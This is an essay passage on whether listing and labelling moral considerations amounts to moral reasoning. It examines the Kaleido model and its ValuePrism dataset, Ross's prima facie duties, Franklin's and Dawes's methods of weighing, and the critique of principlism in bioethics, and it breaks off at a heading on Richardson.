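# Does listing moral considerations count as moral reasoning?

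## What a model that lists and labels values does

Moral reasoning is working out whether an act is right, permissible or wrong. Part of it is noticing what counts for and against the act, and philosophers have long disagreed about how large a part this is. The disagreement now extends to language models, some of which answer a moral question by listing the values, rights and duties that bear on the act and marking each as supporting or opposing it. Such a list might be moral reasoning, one component of it, or only a detailed way of annotating a situation.

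*Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes Kaleido, a system built at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. In one of the paper's examples, Kaleido is given a one-line description of telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings. It generates two values to consider, "honesty" and "friend's well-being", and labels the first as opposing the lie and the second as supporting it. If a user suggests "economic well-being", Kaleido labels that value as irrelevant to the act.

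A *consideration* is a fact or value that counts for or against an act, such as that it would be a lie or that the truth would hurt. Its *valence* is whether it supports the act, opposes it, or could do either, depending on circumstances that the description leaves open. *Relevance* is whether a consideration bears on the case at all, and *weight* is how much it matters there compared with the other considerations present. A consideration can be relevant in two cases but weigh more in one, though people often run relevance and weight together in ordinary speech. Suppose the friend asks in passing whether a haircut suits her, and in a second case she first asks for a promise of complete frankness and gets it. Honesty is relevant and opposes the lie in both cases, but it plausibly weighs more after the promise.

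The *verdict* is the overall judgement of what is right, permissible or wrong in the case. *Weighing* means reaching a verdict by comparing considerations, so that a change in their strength can change the verdict. Kaleido's output on the friend contains two considerations with opposite valences but no verdict, so a reader learns what the choice is about but not whether to lie.

How much of the work is then left? Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, divide moral reasoning into four abilities, which give a rough measure. A reasoner has to

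1. identify the morally relevant facts;
2. convert those facts into moral considerations;
3. weigh the considerations that conflict, with or without the help of principles;
4. recommend a reasonable act that coheres with the weighing.

In the friend's case, the relevant fact is that the truth would hurt her. The consideration is that her well-being supports the lie. Weighing sets her well-being against honesty, and the recommendation is to lie, to tell the truth, or perhaps to find something true and kind to say. A labelled list covers the step from facts to considerations fairly directly. It covers finding the facts only to the extent that the description already contains them, and it stops before the weighing. Zhu and Lazar, whose experiments compare lists by models with lists by philosophers, think moral reasoning consists of organising the relevant considerations into a coherent analysis,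 rather than listing as many as possible.

### How Kaleido makes a list

Kaleido is a small system from 2023. Its main version has three billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and later chat models write far longer moral analyses in ordinary prose. Kaleido is a good place to start because it names a consideration, judges its relevance and labels its direction in separate operations, each with an output that anyone can inspect. A fluent essay by a larger model mixes these operations together.

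Sorensen and colleagues used GPT-4, at the time OpenAI's leading language model, to generate their training data. They started with 1.3 million queries that the public had typed into the online demo of Delphi, an earlier model that gives moral verdicts directly, and filtered these to 31,000 situations. For each situation, they prompted GPT-4 to list any potentially relevant values, rights and duties that people may hold, including ones that oppose each other. GPT-4 also wrote a short explanation of each item and labeled it "supports", "opposes" or "either". The resulting dataset, ValuePrism, has 218,000 items, about seven per situation, and cost $1,043.80 to generate. Some kinds of situation recur often, with 732 about stealing bread to relieve hunger and 62 about lying to friends to spare their feelings or keep the friendship.

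The prompt defined values as goods or ideals that people pursue, such as happiness or justice; rights as claims that individuals have against others or against society; and duties as obligations that people owe whether or not they want to fulfil them. All three count as considerations in the sense above. The researchers found that they could write more precise lists themselves, but that GPT-4 often produced more items. They chose it over human writers partly for this breadth and partly for its lower cost.

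"Thought of" is loose, of course, and what Kaleido learned from this material is quite specific. The team trained it on four tasks.

- *Generation*: the input is a situation, and the output is one value, right or duty.
- *Relevance*: the input is a situation and an item, and the output is yes or no.
- *Valence*: the input is again a situation and an item, and the output is supports, opposes or either.
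- *Explanation*: the input is the same pair, and the output is a sentence on how the item relates to the act. For honesty in the friend's case, the sentence is that someone who values honesty may do better to tell the truth even if it hurts.

The paper accurately describes the explanation as a post-hoc rationale. Kaleido writes it for an item already on the list, without the label as input, so the explanation is not the basis for the label and the two can disagree. In a sample output for "gambling with my boss", Kaleido labels loyalty "opposes" but explains that gambling with the boss may show loyalty if it is occasional or harmless. In another sample, a driver honks ten times at someone who cut in. Kaleido labels respect for others as opposing the honking, but its explanation presents honking as a way of showing respect.

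To build a list, Kaleido generates 100 candidates for the situation, scores each one for relevance and sorts them from highest to lowest. It then goes down the ranking and drops any candidate whose relevance falls below a threshold, which is set separately for values, rights and duties. It also drops any candidate that is too similar to an item already on the list, either in its words or in its embedding, a numerical representation of meaning. Sorensen and colleagues give the example of biking to work instead of driving. "Be environmentally responsible" and "contribute to a cleaner environment" have a similarity of 0.94, so Kaleido keeps only one of them. "Health and fitness" has a similarity of 0.15 and stays. A typical list ends up with about eight items.

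Kaleido relies heavily on its relevance score, which measures less than its name suggests. In training, the positive examples were items GPT-4 had produced for the situation at hand, and the negative examples were items it had produced for other situations. Kaleido thus learned to estimate whether GPT-4 would have listed a given item for a given situation, which is how its developers describe the objective. If GPT-4 left loyalty out of its list for the friend's lie but included it for another situation, the sampling could present loyalty as irrelevant to the lie. The developers also tied the thresholds to GPT-4, setting them to maximise the textual overlap between its lists and Kaleido's.

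To compare Kaleido's relevance scores with human judgement, the team collected 18 people's answers for each of about 700 items and measured how well the score correlated with the share of people who called an item relevant. Across five sizes of the model, the correlation lay between 0.25 and 0.31, and a correlation of 0.31 accounts for about a tenth of the variation. The largest model had the lowest correlation, which the team tentatively attributed to overconfident scores. These figures may understate how well the scores match people's answers. Pairs of annotators gave the same answer about relevance 90 per cent of the time, which suggests that most items sat near one end of the scale, and a narrow spread tends to lower a correlation. Even so, the score is weak evidence of how relevant people find an item, and it is no evidence of how much they think the item matters, because the team did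 not ask them that.

### What people made of the items

Sorensen and colleagues showed each item in a tenth of ValuePrism, with its explanation, to three crowdworkers and asked whether the item was good and whether its valence label was right. All three called the item good in 91 per cent of cases and accepted the label in 87 per cent. When invited to add anything missing, the crowdworkers made a suggestion only 0.35 per cent of the time.

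Annotators were told to rate an item as good if it was relevant, sensible and reasonable, and an item counted as reasonable if someone else could find it so, even if the annotator disagreed with it. The bar was deliberately low because the purpose was to collect the values that different people might hold, so a trivial item can pass. Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that compares agreement with what chance would produce, was 0.04 for quality and 0.12 for valence, where 1 would be perfect agreement. As the paper notes, kappa comes out low whenever nearly all answers are the same. Even so, the ratings mostly establish that the items aren't absurd, and do little to separate better considerations from worse ones.

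The answers differed when the team asked 613 people in the United States, from a range of social and demographic backgrounds, whether they personally agreed with each item. On average they agreed with 81 per cent of the items. They reported a missing perspective 30 per cent of the time, though many did not say what it was. For tipping one's landlord, 8 per cent agreed with a duty of gratitude. People can evidently accept that a consideration belongs on someone's list without including it on their own.

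Length also affects how people rate a list. In another comparison, annotators saw Kaleido's lists beside GPT-4's for 200 situations, with the explanations and labels removed. They preferred Kaleido's standard list, of about eight items, 55.5 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 58 per cent with settings that produced eleven items and fell to 39 per cent with settings that produced five. The longer lists also scored higher for accuracy, at 69 per cent against 32 for the short ones. A longer list may really be better, since it leaves less out. But annotators who follow first impressions, as the instructions recommended, may also mistake fullness for correctness, and the experiment does not separate these two explanations.

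A list of values can miss the fact that matters most in a situation even when every item on it sounds reasonable. One of GPT-4's situations in ValuePrism is giving a Bluetooth speaker to a school for the deaf, and the items address the obvious difficulty, with empathy and a duty to consider the needs of others both opposing the gift. Kaleido does less well on the test situation "showing my blind child a picture". Its output lists education, creativity and a right to access information as supporting the act, and mentions visual aids under the last of these. A duty to respect the child's abilities does refer to the child's visual limitations, but it is labeled "either". Education and creativity are reasonable values, but the output falls short on the first of Zhu and Lazar's abilities, seeing which fact about the situation matters, and the names of the values alone don't show this.

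### From the list to a verdict

Although Kaleido's main output is a list, Sorensen and colleagues also tried a rule for turning the list into a verdict. For an act *a* and the items *v* on its list, the rule is

V(a) = Σ R(v|a) × V(v|a)

Here R(v|a) is the relevance of the item given the act, and V(v|a) is its valence. The formula multiplies each item's valence by its relevance and adds up the results. The valence is best read as three probabilities, one each for supports, opposes and either. Kaleido produces these three numbers, and on test sets without a neutral answer the authors set the "either" part to zero. The sum therefore also has three parts. The paper doesn't give a step for converting them into shares that add up to one, but dividing each part by the total does this.

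In the friend's case, using invented numbers, honesty has a relevance of 0.9 and a valence of 0.05/0.90/0.05 (supports/opposes/either). The friend's well-being has a relevance of 0.95 and a valence of 0.85/0.05/0.10. Compassion, added as a third item, has a relevance of 0.8 and the same valence as the friend's well-being.

| Invented example | Relevance | Supports | Opposes | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
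| Honesty | 0.90 | 0.045 | 0.810 | 0.045 |
| Friend's well-being | 0.95 | 0.808 | 0.048 | 0.095 |
| Sum of the two | 1.85 | 0.853 | 0.858 | 0.140 |
| *Share of the total* | | *0.46* | *0.46* | *0.08* |
| Compassion | 0.80 | 0.680 | 0.040 | 0.080 |
| Sum of the three | 2.65 | 1.533 | 0.898 | 0.220 |
| *Share of the total* | | *0.58* | *0.34* | *0.08* |

With two items on the list, support for the lie and opposition to it are almost exactly tied, at 0.46 each. Adding compassion puts support ahead, 0.58 to 0.34. But compassion for the friend is the same as concern for her well-being, or very nearly the same, so it is hard to say what has changed in the case. A careful person would ask whether compassion adds anything before counting it. This rule gives a consideration more weight when the list includes more items like it. If "truthfulness" were also added, with the same numbers as honesty, opposition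 would lead by 0.48 to 0.44.

The filter for duplicates exists to prevent this, and sometimes it will. If compassion were similar enough to the friend's well-being, it would never reach the list. But the filter compares an item only with others of its own type, values with values and duties with duties, so a value of honesty and a duty to be honest can both get through. The paper's sample outputs contain a clear instance. For "driving at the maximum speed of the road" the list has six opposing items. Safety, a right to safety, and a right to life and physical integrity all concern danger. Rule-following, law-abiding behaviour and a duty to follow traffic laws all concern the law. Two concerns thus enter the sum three times each, against a single entry for efficiency on the other side. (It is also doubtful that the law opposes driving at the maximum speed, if that means the legal limit.)

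Repetition might still carry some information about weight. GPT-4 may tend to mention a serious concern in several forms, in which case counting the mentions would be a crude measure of seriousness, but nothing in the training ensures this. The other factor in the formula, R, does not help, because it is the estimated probability that an item is relevant, and an item can be certainly relevant and hardly matter. In the haircut example, honesty could score close to 1 both before and after the promise of frankness. The rule does weigh items in a formal sense, since a change in R can change the verdict, but R does not measure how much an item matters.

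The paper tests the rule on four collections of human moral judgements and compares it with Delphi. It also tests a light correction, a logistic regression that adjusts the rule's outputs to each collection. The figures are percentages of correct verdicts, and "most common answer" is the score from giving that answer every time.

| Collection | Kaleido's rule | Rule with correction | Most common answer | Delphi |
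|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Frames (online speech) | 64.4 | 69.3 | 63.1 | 82.9 |
| ETHICS | 77.9 | 78.0 | 51.6 | 86.2 |
| Moral Stories | 75.4 | 76.2 | 50.0 | 86.5 |
| Social Chemistry (everyday norms) | 48.2 | 63.0 | 46.7 | 78.0 |

On ETHICS and Moral Stories, the sum clearly helps predict what people judge right and wrong. On the other two collections, the uncorrected rule barely beats giving the same answer every time. Delphi scores higher on all four, by 8 to 30 points before the correction. Its results show that a model can match people's verdicts quite well without producing a list. They don't show that going through a list makes verdicts worse, because Delphi had learned from human verdicts of this kind and Kaleido had not. Success at listing values is not much of a guide to success at matching verdicts, or the reverse.

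The rule's verdict depends on the list by construction, and a user can set any item to zero and see whether the verdict changes. Most models lack this property. When a chat model writes out considerations and then a conclusion, the conclusion may not depend on them.

The sum can also be used to measure conflict. When the items conflict, the three shares are close together, and their entropy, a measure of how evenly a probability is spread, is high. Sorensen and colleagues expected high entropy to mark the cases on which people differ. On MoralChoice, a set of 687 moral scenarios of low ambiguity and 680 of high ambiguity, entropy alone separated the two kinds with an accuracy of 0.81. On Social Chemistry, where the task was to separate norms that nearly everyone shares from norms that fewer than half do, the accuracy was 0.70. The team picked the cut-off that gave the best score in each case,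 which may inflate the figures somewhat. Still, Kaleido had no training on ambiguity or controversy, so the result counts in favour of lists, because it shows that they contain information about where a moral conflict lies even when the balance is unreliable. In the invented example, adding compassion as a third item settles which side leads but only lowers the entropy from 0.91 to 0.89.

In the first of two smaller checks on the labels, the authors varied one sentence. For "Leticia kisses Marco", consent is relevant and gets the label "either". For "Leticia kisses Marco when he doesn't agree", consent opposes the kiss. For "Leticia kisses Marco when he is sick", health, which is not usually relevant to kissing, becomes relevant and opposes it. This is a single example, though the authors report the same behaviour with other variations. It shows that Kaleido does not give each value a fixed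 label but computes the label afresh for each description. However, it labels each value separately, without the rest of the list as input. Whether affection still supports the kiss once Marco has refused depends on how the considerations interact, and Kaleido can take that into account only through the wording of the situation.

The second check tested for false balance, which here means inventing far-fetched points so that every question appears to have two sides. It used ten plainly bad acts and ten plainly good ones. Kaleido generated no supporting items for the bad acts and no opposing items for the good ones. The paper describes this as limited evidence, and the wording of some examples limits it further. "Killing someone without cause" and "breaking a promise without a good reason" already rule out any justification a supporting item might cite. "Genocide" and "neglecting your child"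 are fairer tests because they contain no such clause. None of the twenty examples resembles the cases where false balance does harm, in which one side has a real but weak point and a list gives it the same prominence as the strong ones.

Sorensen and colleagues say that Kaleido focuses on modelling diverse values, not on making judgements. They present the decision rule as an extension and rule out using the dataset for real-world decisions or advice, so it would be unfair to judge Kaleido as a failed theory of moral judgement. It lists considerations, most of which people accept as reasonable, and its labels change sensibly when the case changes. What more would it have to do to be reasoning about whether to lie to the friend?

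### Four answers

One view, which goes back to the British philosopher W. D. Ross and his account of prima facie duties, is that a list of considerations is nearly all of moral reasoning that can be written down. On this view, moving from the list to a verdict takes judgement, and there is no formula for it.

Critics of checklists in bioethics argue that a list with no way to settle conflicts between its items only identifies the problem, so its users must decide on some other basis.

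Moral particularists object to the labels themselves. They hold that a feature that supports an act in one case may oppose it or be irrelevant in another, depending on the other features of the case.

The last view concerns the model more than the list. It holds that a system trained on human writing can reproduce the look of moral deliberation, and that acceptable output of this kind, called moral performance, does not establish moral competence. To be morally competent, a model would have to produce its answers because of the considerations that make them acceptable. Zhu and Lazar trace this distinction to work by Julia Haas and colleagues.

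## The view that listing is the part of moral reasoning that can be set out

In *The Right and the Good* (1930), Ross held that people can know which considerations bear on an act but can only have an opinion about which should prevail. If he was right, a list of considerations contains nearly everything in moral reasoning that anyone can state with confidence.

Ross was arguing against two simpler theories. Immanuel Kant held that some duties, such as telling the truth, allow no exceptions. G. E. Moore held that there is only one duty, to produce as much good as possible. Suppose someone has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose, but could help accident victims by breaking the promise. Ross would break it, as most people would. Moore would say this is right because helping does more good, while Ross would say that in these circumstances relieving distress is more of a duty than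 keeping the promise. If both acts would do equal good, Ross would keep the promise without hesitation, though Moore's theory gives no reason to prefer it.

Ross called keeping the promise and relieving distress *prima facie duties*. A prima facie duty is a feature of an act, such as fulfilling a promise, that would make the act a duty if no other morally significant feature opposed it. He apologised for the name because it suggests something that may turn out to be an illusion, but the promise still counts when the accident justifies breaking it. The person who breaks it feels some compunction and ought to make it up to the friend.

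He suggested seven kinds:

- *fidelity*, which is keeping promises, including an implicit promise not to lie that people make by entering into conversation;
- *reparation* for wrongs one has done;
- *gratitude* for services one has received;
- *justice*, which for Ross meant bringing people's happiness into line with their merit;
- *beneficence*, or improving the condition of others;
- *self-improvement*;
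- *non-maleficence*, or not injuring others, which he thought more binding than beneficence.

Ross did not claim that the list was complete, and later in the chapter he reduced it to five by bringing justice and self-improvement under beneficence. He held that the principles are self-evident, meaning that a mature person who attends to them needs no proof, even if they are not obvious at first. People see that having made one promise is a reason to keep it, then see the same of another, and eventually grasp that this is true of promises as such. He compared this to learning from pairs of matches that two and two make four.

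### From the duties to the verdict

Ross defines the right act as the one, of all those open to a person, with the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness. Kaleido's decision rule computes something similar for a single act, but Ross's definition compares all the acts available. Someone deciding whether to lie to the friend therefore needs separate lists of considerations for lying, telling her the truth, and finding something true and kind to say.

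Ross denied that anyone could calculate the balance. He thought a statement was certain only if it was self-evident or followed validly from self-evident premises, and a verdict on a particular act meets neither condition. It is not self-evident, because when an act has features that count both ways, people know they are taking a moral risk whatever they do, and every act has good and bad effects that nobody can foresee. The verdict also doesn't follow from the principles, because each principle covers one feature of the act and there is no further principle for combining them.

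Ross compared judging an act to judging a poem, which may be beautiful in some respects and not in others. Nobody deduces a poem's overall beauty from a list of its merits and defects. Ross did say that promises, reparation and the return of services usually carry a great deal of weight. Beyond that, he quoted Aristotle, "The decision rests with perception." He thought this perception should follow the fullest reflection on the act, and he called it highly fallible but the only guide we have.

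These claims suggest an argument for lists that goes further than anything Ross wrote.

1. Explicit moral reasoning consists of steps that one person can write down and another can follow.
2. People can write down the considerations that bear on an act, and the direction of each.
3. No procedure leads from those considerations to a verdict.
4. So a list of considerations is all that explicit moral reasoning can contain.

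If this view is right, it is unfair to complain that a model has only listed considerations, since a person could not set out anything more. Ross's chapter gives the view some support. He thought people were more likely to do their duty if they reflected on what counts for and against an act than if they acted without doing so. He also pointed out that his rivals have no procedure either. Moore, for example, recognised several kinds of good, so he had to judge without a rule whether some amount of knowledge was better than some amount of pleasure.

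The weak step is from 3 to 4, because a person can write down a comparison without having a procedure for making it. Ross, for example, imagines that keeping a promise to one man would produce 1,000 units of good for him, while breaking it would produce 1,001 for another man. He argues that such a small difference does not justify breaking the promise, though a much larger one might. Similarly, someone might defend stopping at the accident by saying that the appointment was trivial and the injuries were serious. This adds no new consideration to the list and applies no general rule, but it is plainly a reason for the verdict that another person can follow or dispute.

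A person can therefore weigh duties without having a general method for doing so. Ross describes a person who studies the situation until they form a considered opinion that one duty is more incumbent than the others. Someone who stops after listing the duties has not formed that opinion. The argument does support the weaker conclusion that the list is the part of moral reasoning that rests on general principles, and so the part people can be most sure of.

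### Franklin's columns and Dawes's sums

In a 1772 letter to the English chemist Joseph Priestley, Benjamin Franklin described a way to put some of the weighing on paper too. Priestley had asked for advice on an important decision, and Franklin replied that he didn't know enough to advise him what to decide, but could tell him how. He thought hard cases were difficult mainly because people don't have all the reasons for and against in mind at the same time, so their inclination changes with the reasons they are thinking of. To deal with this, he divided a sheet of paper into two columns, for and against, and filled them in over several days. He then struck out items of equal weight on opposite sides. If one reason on one side seemed equal to two on the other, he struck out all three. He judged from what was left which side had the stronger reasons.

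In the letter, Franklin gives a good reason to write considerations down, which is that people forget them. But every time he strikes out a pair, he has judged that the two weigh the same, and he offers no rule for that judgement. In the haircut example, someone might strike out honesty against the friend's feelings when she asks in passing, but not after the promise of frankness. The sheets for the two cases could contain the same entries, "honesty" and "her feelings", and differ only in what is struck out. A labelled list doesn't show that difference, because it is equivalent to Franklin's sheet before he has struck anything out.

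In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, found that a person making predictions often loses very little by leaving the weights out altogether. Earlier research had shown that a weighted sum of a few measurements, with the weights fitted to past cases, usually predicts outcomes better than experts do. Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan tried sums without fitted weights. Some used equal weights, and others used weights that were random in size but always in the right direction. The table gives the correlation between each kind of prediction and the outcome.

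| Outcome | Average human judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades (judges from Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades (judges from Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Oregon faculty's ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
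| Value of ellipses in a laboratory task | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

Equal weights did better than the average judge every time. They also did better than fitted weights in all three comparisons involving students, because weights fitted to small samples are unstable. Equal weights did clearly worse than fitted weights on psychiatric diagnosis.

Dawes's explanation was that people are good at choosing what to look at and bad at combining it. In one study he cites, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, then rated the overall severity of each case. The ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a statistical model that used the doctors' coded features did predict survival. This supports the case for lists. If the skill lies in noticing the right considerations and knowing which way each one counts, a plain tally of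 a good list may work well, and an expert's unaided weighing may make the result worse.

A case from Denver comes closer to a moral choice. Policymakers choosing a bullet for the city's police could not agree on the relative importance of stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and protecting bystanders. The researchers Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman proposed weighting the three equally. Combined with ballistics experts' ratings of each bullet, equal weights led to one that stopped attackers more effectively than the existing bullet and was less likely to injure, and the city council accepted it. Dawes adds that all but eight bullets were inferior to some other bullet, so any weighting would have picked one of those eight. The result therefore depended mostly on deciding what to compare. The experts' ratings for serious injury and for harm to bystanders were also almost perfectly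 correlated, so equal weights in effect counted one physical property of the bullets twice.

The same results make it hard to credit a model with weighing considerations. If a sum that ignores differences in weight can predict outcomes this well, accurate verdicts cannot show that whoever produced them weighed anything. A weighted sum that closely fits someone's verdicts does not show this either, because it can reproduce the verdicts without describing how the person reached them. Dawes calls a model that does this *paramorphic*, a term he takes from the psychologist Paul Hoffman.

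Only some of this carries over to ethics. Dawes could check predictions against grades and diagnoses, but there is no comparable independent measure of whether a lie was right. His sums also require that a higher value on each measurement makes the same outcome more likely, whatever the other values are. Particularists such as Jonathan Dancy deny that moral considerations work this way.

Another limit matters for conflicts in particular. Different weightings give similar results so long as the measurements do not pull against each other, and in a moral dilemma they do. Suppose one person counts honesty double, a second counts kindness double and a third just adds the two. If honest acts are no more or less likely to be kind than other acts, the first two people's scores correlate at 0.80, which is Dawes's own figure for sums of this form. The rest of the table follows from the same calculation.[^]

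| Correlation between honesty and kindness | Honesty double and kindness double | Plain tally and either of these |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| −0.8 | 0.00 | 0.71 |

When honest acts are usually unkind, people with opposite priorities no longer agree, and a simple count of considerations predicts both sides' verdicts less well. We can therefore learn more about how people weigh considerations from these cases than from an ordinary mixture, though the count still does better than one might expect.

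### Is the list only a heap?

Many philosophers have thought the list itself arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) recounts H. W. B. Joseph's 1931 objection that our obligations are not a heap of unrelated obligations. If nothing explains why these duties are on the list and others are not, people who disagree about the list can only report different intuitions.

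David McNaughton replies in *An Unconnected Heap of Duties?* (1996) that Ross's list has more structure than its critics noticed. It is meant to contain only basic duties, from which others derive. The duty to obey the law, for example, comes from gratitude for its benefits, an implicit promise to obey and the good that laws do. Under a very bad government, the laws do no good, so the duty is weaker. The duty not to lie comes from fidelity and non-maleficence, since a lie breaks the implicit promise made in conversation and normally injures the person deceived. In the card game Cheat, where players have to lie, arguably neither duty applies, so lying is not even prima facie wrong.

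People who disagree over the list can therefore argue about whether one item derives from another, or whether two items are instances of the same basic duty. These questions are a better test for duplicates than similarity of wording. For instance, compassion for the friend and concern for her well-being both come under beneficence. McNaughton compares the basic duties to Euclid's five axioms, which nobody calls a heap merely because none derives from the others.

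Robert Audi (2004), in *The good in the right*, seeks more unity among Ross's duties by using Kant's principle that people should treat one another as ends and never merely as means to organise and support them. On his account, the duties keep their independent authority, so a person can know that promises bind without first deriving this from Kant's principle. McNaughton accepts that someone could know a principle both directly and by derivation, but wonders whether duties that rest on a single foundation would still be distinct.

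Audi's list is also longer than Ross's, with ten principles according to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *The Good in the Right*. They include veracity, respectfulness and a duty to enhance and preserve freedom. Ross had derived the duty not to lie from other duties, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that they could account for all of it. A lie that harms nobody may still bypass another person's will in an objectionable way. Someone who judges the case as a whole can leave open whether veracity is a separate duty, because a lie is no worse for falling under two entries on the list, whereas a second entry could change the verdict of someone who tallies them.

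The other common complaint is that Ross gives no guidance when duties conflict. John Rawls thought that a theory with several principles and no account of how to weigh them was only "half a conception". McNaughton replies that Ross's position lies between ranking duties in a fixed order and judging each case afresh. Because fidelity is distinct from beneficence, it adds weight of its own. If two acts would do equal good, the one that keeps a promise is right. If breaking the promise would do more good, the extra good must outweigh the promise, and a solemn promise requires more extra good than a casual one.

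McNaughton also considers a stronger reading, on which some instances of a duty are so serious that no amount of good could outweigh them. He finds this unattractive for promises but thinks it may be true of killing an innocent child. If it is, no additive model with finite weights can represent the duty, because enough small benefits would exceed any fixed penalty.

Audi thinks Kant's principle can help with conflicts too, and that Ross was too pessimistic about it, though he does not think relying on practical wisdom in some cases is a fatal defect. Neither he nor McNaughton gives a formula for reaching the verdict, but their replies count against the claim that explicit moral reasoning ends with the list. People can argue in writing about whether one duty derives from another, how much good it takes to outweigh a promise, and whether an act treats someone merely as a means.

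## The view that a list needs a way of weighing

The complaint that Ross gives no guidance when duties conflict has practical consequences in medicine, where doctors and hospital ethics committees often work from a short list of moral principles. The best-known list comes from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, first published in 1979 and revised through eight editions. Its four principles are respect for autonomy (people's ability to make their own decisions), nonmaleficence (not causing harm), beneficence (doing good) and justice.

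Suppose a patient has an infection that will probably kill him, and an antibiotic would almost certainly cure it. He is a competent adult, but he refuses the drug because he is frightened of all medicines. His doctor can accept the refusal or try again to change his mind. Respect for autonomy is a reason to accept the refusal, and beneficence is a reason to try again. A model that labels considerations could easily list both, and the doctor would still not know what to do.

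### The checklist critique

K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert coined the word "principlism" in their 1990 article *A Critique of Principlism* to name what they thought was wrong with this approach. They later developed the criticism with Charles Culver. *Principlism, common morality and the normative independence of biomedical ethics* (Annoni, 2026) traces their argument, which runs roughly as follows.

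1. In a moral theory, a principle guides action because it is shorthand for the whole theory. Someone unsure how to apply John Stuart Mill's principle of utility can go back to utilitarianism for an answer.
2. The four principles are not shorthand for any one theory. Each takes its theme from a different one, such as autonomy from Kant and justice from Rawls, and nothing connects them.
3. So when two of them conflict, as they do over the antibiotic, the doctor has no theory to go back to.
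4. When they don't conflict, she can see what to do without them.
5. The principles therefore guide people only when they need no guidance. The rest of the time they are reminders of things to consider.

The critics thought justice was the clearest example. Beauchamp and Childress recommend fair distribution without endorsing any account of what is fair, so the principle works "simply as a checklist of moral concerns".

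The critics also thought the list too easy to abuse. Two doctors can go through the same four principles, weigh them differently and reach opposite verdicts, and each can claim to have applied the principles properly. A doctor who has already made a decision can pick whichever principle supports it. The principles are then better suited to justifying a decision afterward than to guiding it.

Step 4 goes too far, because a list can remind people of something they have overlooked, which was Franklin's reason for writing his columns. A doctor preoccupied with the infection may never have asked why the patient is refusing, and seeing the word "autonomy" on a checklist might prompt her to ask. But the critique is right that the list can't help her further once she has both considerations in mind.

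Clouser, Gert and Culver made another objection that applies to support-or-oppose labels. They distinguished moral rules from moral ideals. A rule, such as the one against deceiving people, prohibits causing harm, and everyone can follow it all the time. An ideal encourages people to prevent or relieve harm, but morality requires this only of those who have a particular duty to do it. Respect for autonomy, as Beauchamp and Childress present it, covers both. It forbids the doctor to deceive the patient and encourages her to help him think through his decision. Labeling an act as supported by respect for autonomy therefore doesn't show whether the act is required or merely admirable.

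Beauchamp and Childress replied that morality does require some beneficence, and pointed out that Gert himself accepted a duty to help a child who collapses in one's arms. Doctors also have duties that come with their job. This is a good reply to the claim that beneficence is only an ideal, but someone still has to work out which good deeds the doctor owes the patient, because the label "beneficence" doesn't specify them.

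The critics had their own two-step procedure. First, describe the case using only morally relevant features that anyone could understand. Then ask what would follow if everyone knew that people may act this way in such cases. The act is strongly justified if all moral agents would favour allowing it publicly, unjustified if none would, and controversial if they would disagree. Little harm would follow if everyone knew that doctors may ask a frightened patient twice. But if everyone knew that doctors may hide drugs in the food of patients who refuse them, many people would be afraid to go into hospital. The procedure therefore gives some guidance that the four principles don't. In the hardest conflicts, though, the result is likely to be "controversial", so a doctor may still have to decide for herself even with a systematic theory.

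### When one principle may override another

Beauchamp and Childress accepted that the principles are little more than a classification scheme until people interpret them and connect them to other norms. But they denied that anyone starts from the bare principles. A doctor also has her moral intuitions, the law, and the norms of her profession and the wider community. *The Nature of Applied Ethics* (Beauchamp 2003) leaves open exactly how things like paradigm cases, empirical data and organisational experience should supplement principles. Beauchamp has also described the principles as firm obligations, stronger than rules of thumb but not absolute. When two conflict, the best course is often to fulfil part of each.

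When norms conflict, he and Childress recommend *balancing*, which they define as reasoning about which should prevail. *Compassionate Principlism* quotes their example of a doctor who has promised to take her son to the library but has a patient in urgent need. She considers how much the trip matters to her son today, whether they could go later and whether a colleague could take the patient. If the patient is likely to die without her, the patient's life weighs more.

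They also set conditions on overriding a norm. *Challenging Operations*, an article on ethical decisions in humanitarian aid, lists six from the 2009 edition of the textbook:

- there are good reasons to act on the overriding norm rather than the one it infringes;
- the aim that justifies the infringement has a realistic prospect of success;
- no morally preferable alternative is available;
- the infringement is the smallest that will achieve the aim;
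- the person acting has minimised its bad effects;
- they have treated everyone affected impartially.

These conditions are useful in the antibiotic case. Hiding the drug in the patient's food fails the third and fourth if a calm conversation about his fear might work. Pressing him for an hour fails the fourth if ten minutes would do. But the first condition leaves the original problem unsolved, because it requires the doctor to have good reasons for putting his life ahead of his refusal without helping her find them. The other five mostly limit how she may act once she has decided that his life matters more.

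This list of conditions may also contain duplicates, as a list of values can. Childress and colleagues proposed a similar set for public health, which gives priority to paying people with tuberculosis to finish their treatment over detaining them. *Necessity and least infringement conditions in public health ethics* argues that two conditions in that set, that an infringement be necessary and that it be the least possible, are logically equivalent. The third and fourth conditions above look like the same pair.

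The sixth condition requires impartiality, which Beauchamp and Childress never define. Annoni considers this a defect of their whole method, including balancing. The doctor assesses the reasons, assigns the weights and reaches the verdict, so she is a judge in her own case. If she finds the patient exhausting, she may give his refusal more weight than it deserves, and the method includes no way to detect this. Annoni argues that Beauchamp and Childress cannot fix this without adopting at least a minimal moral theory, which they have always declined to do. This seems right as a criticism of their guarantee of impartiality, but the doctor may not need a theory to notice her own bias, since she could ask a colleague to go through her reasons.

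### Richardson's alternative

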